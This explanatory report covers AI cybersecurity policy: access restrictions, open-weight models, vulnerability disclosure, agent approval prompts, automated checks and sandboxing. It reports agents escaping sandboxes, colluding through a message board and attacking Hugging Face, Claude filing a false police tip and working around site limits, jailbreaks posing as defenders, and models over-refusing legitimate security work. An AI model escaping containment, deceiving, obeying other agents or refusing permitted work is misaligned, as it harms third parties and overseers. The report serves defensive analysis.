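These figures measure how often the models comply with one set of requests, and an attacker may phrase his requests in ways that the test didn't include. They also don't measure how well OpenAI chooses its approved users. OpenAI had to remove access from some individual Blue accounts after it found a technical error in its verification process. Restricting access also gives attackers a reason to steal an approved account. The physical keys matter because someone who has stolen only a password can't log in without the key.

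### Filters, limits and bans

People who haven't applied for special access use the same developers' models through misuse filters, programs that screen requests and can block them, slow them down or pass them to a weaker model. The filters flag some legitimate requests and miss some harmful ones because a request often doesn't reveal what the user intends. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were having their requests refused at high rates.

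An attacker can pretend to be a defender. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used the company's Claude model against about thirty organisations. The attackers claimed to work for a security firm and divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. They broke into a few of their targets. Anthropic investigated for about ten days, banned the accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. The bans interrupted the campaign, though too late for some victims, and the monitoring gave other targets information they could act on.

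Rate limits are a cruder tool. Searching a large program for flaws can take a huge number of requests, so capping each account's use slows the search or forces the attacker to get more accounts. This hinders amateurs more than well-funded groups.

Filters, caps and bans work only if the developer controls access to the model. None of them applies to an open-weight model running on the user's own computer. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the safety nonprofit SaferAI found that one such model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was set. Attackers blocked from a restricted model can therefore easily switch to an open-weight one. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they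 could get round GLM-5.2's remaining limits. These posts show interest in the model but not how many attacks moved to it.

### How much time the restrictions buy

Restricting access to closed models is most useful while open-weight models are behind. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as high on its index for cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

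The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap in its own tests, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically minded novice to expert, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network of about 20 machines, and estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model nearly seven months older.

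AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for models released during most of 2025, so the gap seems to be narrowing. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and the networks had no active defenders. The open models also wouldn't cost attackers more, since a full attempt on a network cost about $85 with the closed models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

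Epoch's index is a better guide to the gap than any single test because it combines several. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can find known flaws, beating both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That result suggests a much smaller gap, but Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically for such work, and it trailed both other models on a test of building exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw).

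If the six-to-seven-month gap also applied to Claude Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would arrive around October or November 2026. It could take longer, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. Epoch researchers estimated that it was about seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits, according to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki. AISI also warns that its results don't predict how quickly open models will match that advance.

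Uren (2026) goes too far in arguing, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open-weight models have already made it impossible to keep these cyber capabilities from criminals. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A gap of a few months matters if defenders can repair a lot of software in that time, but it won't stop attackers who can already do what they want with last year's capabilities.

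### How much defenders have fixed

Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and use and which volunteers often maintain. The table includes flaws of every severity. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from the current version of that page (Anthropic, 2026).

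| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patches that Anthropic knows of | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws by November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about a sixth, and confirmed 6,009 of those (94%) as real. The number of known patches grew more than sixfold in just over five months, while the number of reported flaws without a known patch roughly tripled.

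#### A worked example

The value of a head start depends heavily on how fast defenders work. Suppose that they fix the same fraction *r* of the remaining flaws each month. After *n* months, the share they have fixed is:

*share fixed = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ*

If 10% of the remaining flaws are fixed each month, 47% are fixed within six months (1 − 0.9⁶). At 30% a month, 88% are (1 − 0.7⁶). Tripling the monthly rate therefore leaves 12% of the flaws open instead of 53%, less than a quarter as many.

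The difference is larger when an attacker needs only one flaw to get in. If a hospital's network has three of these flaws, each with the same independent chance of being fixed, the chance that all three are fixed within six months is about 10% at the slow rate and 69% at the fast one.

Open-source maintainers seem to be patching flaws more slowly than either rate. Even if every patch since May had gone to the 1,499 flaws already waiting then, maintainers would have fixed only 35% of them by November. That is about 8% a month, or 39% over six months. The true rate for those flaws is probably lower, since some patches must have gone to newer reports.

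This estimate could still be too pessimistic. Anthropic misses some patches because maintainers don't always announce them. It also sent 3,225 of the November reports to maintainers without outside review, and some of those may be false alarms that need no patch. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, complains that Anthropic withholds the details needed to check its figures (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*).

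#### Firms that fix their own software

Companies that use these models on their own code have fixed flaws much faster. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In a May update on Glasswing, Anthropic reported that customers had used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It attributes the speed largely to these firms fixing their own code without having to wait for volunteers.

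Early access to a better model doesn't account for all of the gain. Epoch's analysis, as summarised by jc-aiwiki, found that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovering flaws was unclear, because Glasswing's partners had also spent much more on looking for them. More searches with an ordinary public model might have found some of the same flaws. Either way, people who can check and repair software are now the scarce resource. Restricting a model doesn't supply more of them, but it gives existing maintainers more time before attackers have the same tools.

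### Telling the maintainer first

Security researchers have long used coordinated vulnerability disclosure to inform defenders without informing attackers. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maintainer, who has time to write a patch before the details become public. The usual deadline for publishing the details is 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch. While the details are still secret, Anthropic also publishes a hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) of each finding. Once the details are public, anyone can check them against the hash to verify what Anthropic knew and when.

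Maintainers also need time to act on private reports. By November, they had responded to 3,635 of Anthropic's 5,087 reports, or 71%, but had released far fewer patches. Several told Anthropic in the spring that they were overloaded, partly because they were also getting a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Once maintainers have more reports than they can handle, another one adds to their queue without making anybody safer. A report with a tested patch would help them more.

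Releasing a patch, the final stage of disclosure, has become riskier. Attackers can use the patch to find the flaw, and anyone who hasn't installed it remains exposed. Working backwards from a patch to an attack used to require rare skills. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working exploits for eight. It built eight more from 21 patches to the core of Windows.

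Keeping Mythos Preview away from attackers doesn't remove this danger. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published these fixes in its code but had not yet shipped them to users. The six-to-seven-month gap therefore offers little protection against attacks on flaws that maintainers have just fixed, though it matters more for flaws that nobody else has found. The best defence for recently fixed flaws is to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it, for example through automatic updates, which also don't require users to read a notice.

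### The dispute over weaknesses in cryptography

A program usually has a maintainer who can fix its flaws. A weakness in the mathematics behind encryption is harder to fix because many products use the same methods, and each has to switch to a different one.

In July 2026 Anthropic published two such weaknesses. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them carried little risk. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly be better. The world is moving to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist attacks by quantum computers, and it is better to find the weak candidates before everybody adopts them.

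The findings that became public in December were more serious because they affected cryptography already in use. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government. They said the public faced no immediate threat and the main post-quantum standards were unaffected. They named no algorithm and won't publish their methods, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

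Two disagreements followed, one of them over whether the research should continue. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause the research, and that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the results. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, disputes the reports of a pause request. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom the joint statement cites, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

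Goldwasser's argument is strong. Two companies independently found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that a third could too. A pause would bind only the companies that agreed to it, and it could leave defenders unaware of a weakness that somebody else was already using. The fear that findings could be stolen is reasonable, but securing them better would address it more directly than not looking for weaknesses.

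The other disagreement was over how alarming the news was. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, it and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled financial markets.

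Withholding the technical details was probably right, at least for now. Most organisations should move to post-quantum cryptography sooner whichever algorithm is weak, so the details would help attackers far more than they would help most organisations. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own moves forward to the first half of 2027. But without the details, a hospital that can't replace everything at once has a harder time deciding which systems to replace first, and outsiders can't check whether the claim of "no immediate threat" is correct.

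### Training people to spot phishing

Most potential victims of a cyberattack don't maintain the software they use and can't patch it. Employers often try to protect them by teaching them to recognise phishing, messages that trick people into opening a malicious link or giving away a password. This training is a simple form of disclosure, and it has been tested on a large scale.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues ran ten simulated phishing campaigns in an eight-month randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. Employees in the trained groups who fell for a message saw one of several kinds of training page, while the control group saw no training. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Employees who had recently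 taken the hospital's compulsory annual course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

In about three-quarters of cases, people spent a minute or less on the training page, so the disclosure failed, as passive warnings do, because people paid it too little attention. People who completed an interactive lesson were less likely to be fooled later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The content of the phishing message mattered far more than the training. Under 2% of recipients clicked on a link to update an email password, but about 30% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. AI makes it easier to write a tempting message for each target, so training may have to counter more persuasive messages in future.

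Technical protection requires less of people. A physical security key, like those OpenAI requires for individual Daybreak users, checks the website's address before it responds. If an employee types a password into a convincing copy of the login page, the key still won't give the attacker what they need to log in. In 2018 Google told the security journalist Brian Krebs that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring such keys in early 2017. Google reported this itself and had no control group, so we can't compare it directly with the 1.7 points. But the effect should be large, because the key works even when the employee is completely fooled.

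The keys don't stop phishing that tricks an employee into paying a false invoice or installing malware. An employer can add other obstacles to those attacks, such as requiring a second person to approve large payments.

### The case for open access

Critics of restricted access argue that it leaves defenders dependent on a few companies. Organisations that wanted Mythos Preview in spring 2026 had to persuade Anthropic, and many spent two months lobbying for it, according to Axios. Even approved users can lose access suddenly. On 12 June the White House told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company responded by disabling both models for everybody. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes security firms' frustration.

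Nobody can switch off an open-weight model that a defender has downloaded. AISI lists this among the advantages of open-weight models, along with the ability to keep sensitive data in-house, adapt the model to a particular task and do safety research that requires the weights. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) adds competition and transparency. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026, and that Hugging Face used an open model to defend itself.

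The main reply is that open release can't be undone. If a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, its developer can add filters, ban users or withdraw it. Once people have copied an open model, its developer can do none of this, and users can remove any safeguards it came with. Open release also gives attackers and defenders the model on the same day, but an attacker can use a single flaw as soon as he has a working exploit, while defenders need weeks or months to patch the flaws they find and get the patches installed.

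The disagreement therefore depends largely on how fast defenders can act. If AI models could write, test and install most patches within days, the defenders' disadvantage would shrink and the case for openness would be much stronger. Firefox may be close to that point, but volunteer projects with thousands of reported vulnerabilities still unpatched are far from it.

As a compromise, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, and then let anyone download it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks is enough time to warn maintainers about the worst flaws, but not to make most repairs. At the rates in the worked example, defenders would fix about 5% of the remaining flaws in half a month if they worked slowly, and 16% if they worked fast. A longer delay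 would help more, but only until another developer released the weights of an equally capable model.

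## Whether human approval makes AI agents safe

Checking who may use a model doesn't help when the user means well and the AI makes the mistake. An AI agent that writes software can delete files or send private data to the wrong place while trying to do what its user asked. The usual safeguard is an approval prompt, which stops the agent only until the user clicks "allow". To refuse a dangerous command, the user has to recognise it among many harmless ones.

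Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might attempt something dangerous. It may be overeager, for example by using a password it happened to find. It may misjudge the consequences, for example by mistaking a shared system for a test system. Someone may have planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads (prompt injection). Or the agent may pursue a goal of its own. In the first two cases the request looks like ordinary work, so it is easy to approve.

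### How often people refuse

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported 93%.

Most requests are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that users are careless. To measure how often users catch dangerous requests when prompted for approval, researchers have to insert a request known to be dangerous and record who refuses it.

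Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands when an AI agent asks for approval. The study had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in an environment built for it. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

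Anthropic used the result to justify replacing prompts with its own automated check. The testers may also have been less careful than real users, because none of their own files were at risk, but they knew they were being evaluated, which would normally make people more careful. Even if real users were three times as good at catching dangerous commands, they would still approve most of them.

By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off.

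People who are careful in other ways can still approve actions carelessly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code afterwards doesn't make up for this, since a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

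In a survey, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents were more likely to approve an AI agent's actions without close review. This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents and also approve more requests. The survey relied on volunteers' own accounts, so it can't establish the reason, but it gives little reason to hope that telling developers about the risks would be enough to make them review actions closely.

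### Why attention fades

People pay less attention to a signal after they have met it many times and nothing bad has happened. Wu and colleagues cite research that found this effect, called habituation, in people's responses to repeated warnings. It isn't inevitable, since browser warnings usually keep people away from malware and phishing sites. Most people see those warnings rarely, and the warnings usually mark a real danger. A coding agent's prompts, however, appear constantly and almost always concern harmless actions, so users learn to choose "allow".

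Reading an agent's requests carefully can take a lot of time for little return. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests each working day, one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and each takes 15 seconds to read properly. A careful user would spend 25 minutes a day reading and would see one dangerous request every ten working days on average, after about four hours of reading.

Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when in a hurry. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect fatigue rather than growing trust.

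A milder version of this appears in code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the same people's earlier and later reviews of changes AI agents proposed to open-source software. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The changes didn't get smaller, and approval of changes written by humans fell over the same period. Reviewers also put less effort into comments as their workload grew, which fits habituation better than the possibility that they had learned which agents deserved trust. They still approved little more than a third of the agents' changes, compared with 97% for permission prompts.

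Experienced users supervise agents differently from new ones. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in.

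That is plausible, but it doesn't show that experienced users catch dangerous actions more often. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). An interruption may also come too late if the agent has already deleted something.

### Asking twice or asking less

One possible remedy is to make the approval button harder to press. The closest experiment made it harder for users to consult a model, rather than for an agent to act. Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, gave 100 Americans 60 multiple-choice questions on foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology. Participants could press a button to see an AI model's answer. In one group, people who had beaten the model on a topic in a short quiz had to press a second button to see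 its answers on that topic. A message beside the second button compared their estimated score with the model's and asked whether they really wanted to see the answer.

The group with the second button asked for the AI's answer significantly less often on all four topics, and its accuracy did not change significantly. If people can do as well with less help, a small obstacle may be an easy way to reduce overreliance. With only 100 participants, though, the experiment could have missed a modest loss of accuracy. It also couldn't separate the effect of the extra click from that of the message telling people they were better than the model.

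Requests for help also fell in biology, where nobody had encountered the second button because nobody had beaten the model in the quiz. Collins and colleagues suggest that participants applied their lower opinion of the model to every topic, or became more confident in themselves. This kind of spillover is usually welcome in crime prevention, but here it may have discouraged people from using the model on the topic where it was most likely to know more than they did.

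Requiring a second click would probably work less well for an agent's requests than for AI help on a quiz. Someone answering a quiz can skip the AI's help and carry on, but someone who refuses an agent's request holds up her own work. She would also face the extra click dozens of times a day, which might lead her to turn prompts off.

Asking for approval less often looks more promising. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections must be about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans.

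A tool could also prompt the user only before actions that can't be undone. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its API, which other companies use to build products, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same share applied to coding, a user who now sees 100 prompts a day would see about one. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that each prompt show whether the user could reverse the action. But the tool would have to judge this correctly, and the 0.8% is itself an AI model's estimate. If the tool mistook a permanent deletion for a reversible one, it would go ahead without asking the user.

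### Letting software refuse

In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers, replacing most approval prompts. A second AI model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and blocks actions that look destructive or go beyond what the user authorised. The agent then looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

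The check blocked 937 of the experiment's 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), far more than the testers did. The table shows how much their decisions overlapped. Anthropic published the figures 800 and 6, and the other two follow from its totals.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Check blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

Adding the testers' review to the check would have caught only six more dangerous commands. The testers refused 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only about 5% of those the check let through (6 of 116). A tired human reviewer therefore adds little as a second layer, at least for commands like these.

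The check does worse on real mistakes. Anthropic tried an earlier version on 52 actions in which Claude had overstepped during employees' work, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the check might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says the check shouldn't replace careful human review of important systems.

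An agent that doesn't stop to ask also gets more work done, which gives it more chances to do damage. In the experiment, the check let through 116 dangerous commands, compared with 910 for the testers. It would lose this advantage if unattended agents attempted about eight times as many dangerous actions. That seems unlikely, since Anthropic reports that business users of the check submit about 25% more code changes, although longer tasks may also be riskier.

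Weaker evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the check. But users chose the mode and may have used the two modes for different kinds of tasks.

An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models through prompt injection with the check on, and none succeeded. But with neither the check nor prompts, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so nearly all the protection came from the models' own resistance.

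### Limits that work when nobody notices

An automated check still has to recognise danger. Other measures limit the damage even if neither the user nor the software notices anything wrong.

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to clean up the customer database. She means the duplicate records in a test copy. The agent finds a password for the live database, decides that customers who haven't ordered for two years should be removed, and prepares to delete 40,000 of them. This example is invented, but Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes similar ones. One agent deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, and another tried to change the structure of a live database.

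Separating the test and live systems is probably the best place to start, because it works no matter what the agent has misunderstood. If the password to the live database isn't stored anywhere the agent can reach, the agent can damage only the test copy. The developer can then review the result once, before she applies it to the live database, instead of reading hundreds of commands.

**Narrow permissions.** When a job requires the live database, the shop can give the agent an account that can read and merge customer records but not delete them. The database will then refuse a deletion even if the developer has approved it. However, agents often look for another route after a refusal. In one case from Anthropic's log, an agent met a login error and began searching for other credentials. A narrow account protects the shop only if the agent can't get into broader ones. *Let the Agent Do It?*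 adds that an agent can respect its permissions and still do more than the user intended. For example, the shop's agent could merge the records of two different customers who share a name.

A sandbox with no outside connection would stop the agent if it tried to post the customer list on a public website while looking for help with an error. Claude tried something similar inside Anthropic. When it couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and the automated check blocked it. Anthropic says that sandboxes are safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new ability, and that any task that needs the network weakens the isolation. It gives no measurement of how much harm they prevent.

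**Limits on actions and spending.** If the database allows the agent 100 deletions an hour, a developer who checks after eight hours will find 800 customers missing instead of 40,000. A $50 spending limit caps the bill if the agent rents computing power and gets stuck in a loop. The deletion limit works without anyone judging each deletion, but someone still has to check the database eventually. A cap is also useless if one action can do all the damage, such as a command that deletes the whole database.

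**Reversible actions.** The database could hide deleted records for 30 days before erasing them, so that the developer could restore all 40,000 if she noticed in time. Disclosure becomes useful again here, because a daily summary that reads "40,000 customers deleted" would alert her while she can still restore them. Some actions can't be reversed, however, such as sending the customer list to a stranger.

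Many developers want limits like these. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses were requests for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The worst known failure of such limits happened at OpenAI in July 2026, during a test of how well its models could hack. Restrictions on who may use a powerful model did not help, because OpenAI ran the models itself. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored rather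 than to steal answers.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents' sandboxes were meant to have no internet access, but the agents could install software through a shared internal service that was connected to the internet. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this service to reach each other and the outside world. The sandboxes therefore shared a weak point, and an agent that found a way out could tell the others.

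Having people approve each action would have been impractical, since the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Some agents sought approval from each other instead. One waited to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. An approval system has to verify that permission comes from a person who is entitled to give it.

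Many of the agents were also working on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI now trains its models to report a broken task or stop safely instead of trying riskier and riskier methods.

OpenAI had left out several safeguards that its customers' agents have. In a later experiment, the company found that its ordinary ChatGPT set-up and instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test, although it already understood the problem by then. The tests launched tens of thousands of agents, so even rare behaviour could still have appeared, and a single successful agent could have shared its method with the others.

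#### Warnings that didn't stop the test

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. The dates below come from OpenAI's account and from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and others reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff decide not to stop the test |
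| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident; it rebuilds the shared service, then resumes testing |
| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses a break-in |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to discover what the agents have been doing |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |

The June alert had the same weakness as an approval prompt. It gave people information but left them to decide whether to stop the agents, and they let the agents continue. The people who handled the July outage also didn't know what their colleagues had seen in May.

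OpenAI has since made pausing the default response to its most severe alerts. Staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so the agents no longer keep running because the person reading the alert is confused or hesitant.

OpenAI also says that its system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running on these tests. That estimate is for OpenAI's current system, which may differ from the one it had in July. As with the June alert, someone would also have had to act on the warning.

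Hugging Face had to respond to the attack without knowing who was behind it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials its agents had used, and found that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had detected the attack and limited the damage before OpenAI could warn it.

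### Claude on real websites

Sometimes the barrier meant to contain an agent is missing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. An outside company's test environment had been set up incorrectly, which left the models connected to the internet. A company that relies on a sandbox should therefore check that it is closed before each test.

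In October Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting round restrictions on data that required payment or special access. US government agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and says they had minimal real-world effect. Most involved what it calls persistence, where Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't complete a task.

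In one case, Claude had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. An ordinary spam filter probably prevented the harm, without anyone having to recognise that an AI had written the tip.

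The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The delay did little damage because nobody had acted on the tip. If the tip had got past the filter, detectives could have spent weeks following a false lead before anyone told them to stop.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This separates test systems from live ones, as the online shop could do with its database. Claude could have submitted the same false tip on a copy of the police website without sending it to anyone.

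## What each strategy costs, and who can check that it works

When Anthropic cuts off live web access for its own tests, it inconveniences few people outside the company. Restrictions on a public product affect millions of users, most of whom mean no harm. Labeling requirements also affect harmless people, but usually less severely. Someone who has to label a video can still publish it, whereas a security researcher whose request is refused has to find another tool.

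### Refusing the defenders

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often AI models refuse legitimate security work. They analysed 2,390 requests, all legitimate, from a US college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of them, a figure that includes evasive and uselessly vague answers.

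| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a system's defences | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The models refused students more often when they said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests that included a statement such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the statements, refusals fell to 13.7%, so any difference in how sensitive the requests were probably explains only a small part of the gap. The models may have learned to refuse requests that include such claims because attackers make them too, as the group that used Claude for espionage did.

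These percentages come from 2024 models, so they are out of date, but the problem remains because an attacker can still type the same words as a defender.

Anthropic's filters now deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In June, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's filters and had it identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one. Anthropic then trained a stricter filter, which blocks their method more than 99% of the time but also flags more ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic reports that every other model it tested could write the same exploit, so the stricter filter inconvenienced legitimate users while doing little to limit attackers.

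The margin was even wider in biology, where Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 became more useful for questions about symptoms and lab results, but still not for professional drug development. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months, which would have been worse for everyone who doesn't ask about biology.

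An average can hide how unevenly this burden falls. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic said that Fable 5 diverted requests in under 5% of sessions, but most people never ask about malware or viruses. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* shows a diversion rate of 100% on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark.

#### Proving who you are

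Checking identities lets a developer relax its filters for the right people, but it burdens the people who apply. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude to look for security problems in a product he works on. Claude found one that took a single line to fix, and then its safeguards stopped the work. To apply for an exemption, he would have had to submit an ID or passport, wait several business days and give up any arrangement that kept Anthropic from storing his data, with no guarantee of approval.

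KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) points out that Anthropic's rules allow people to test their own systems, and that a blocked request doesn't in itself count as a violation. The engineer finished the job with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. This is one man's angry account, but larger organisations have had the same problem. Soni and Singh of Reuters report that Hugging Face used an older GLM model during the July break-in because leading US models declined to analyse data from the attack. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* argues that each refusal during a live attack forces an analyst back to manual work, while the attacker loses no time.

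Researchers who pass the check are still sometimes refused. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports complaints from verified researchers that the same request may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next.

Some people can't meet the requirements for access. OpenAI's rules exclude a talented 17-year-old or an individual who can't get a physical security key. A researcher living under a hostile government may have good reason not to send a passport scan to a foreign company. Developers could show how serious this problem is by publishing how many applicants they reject and why.

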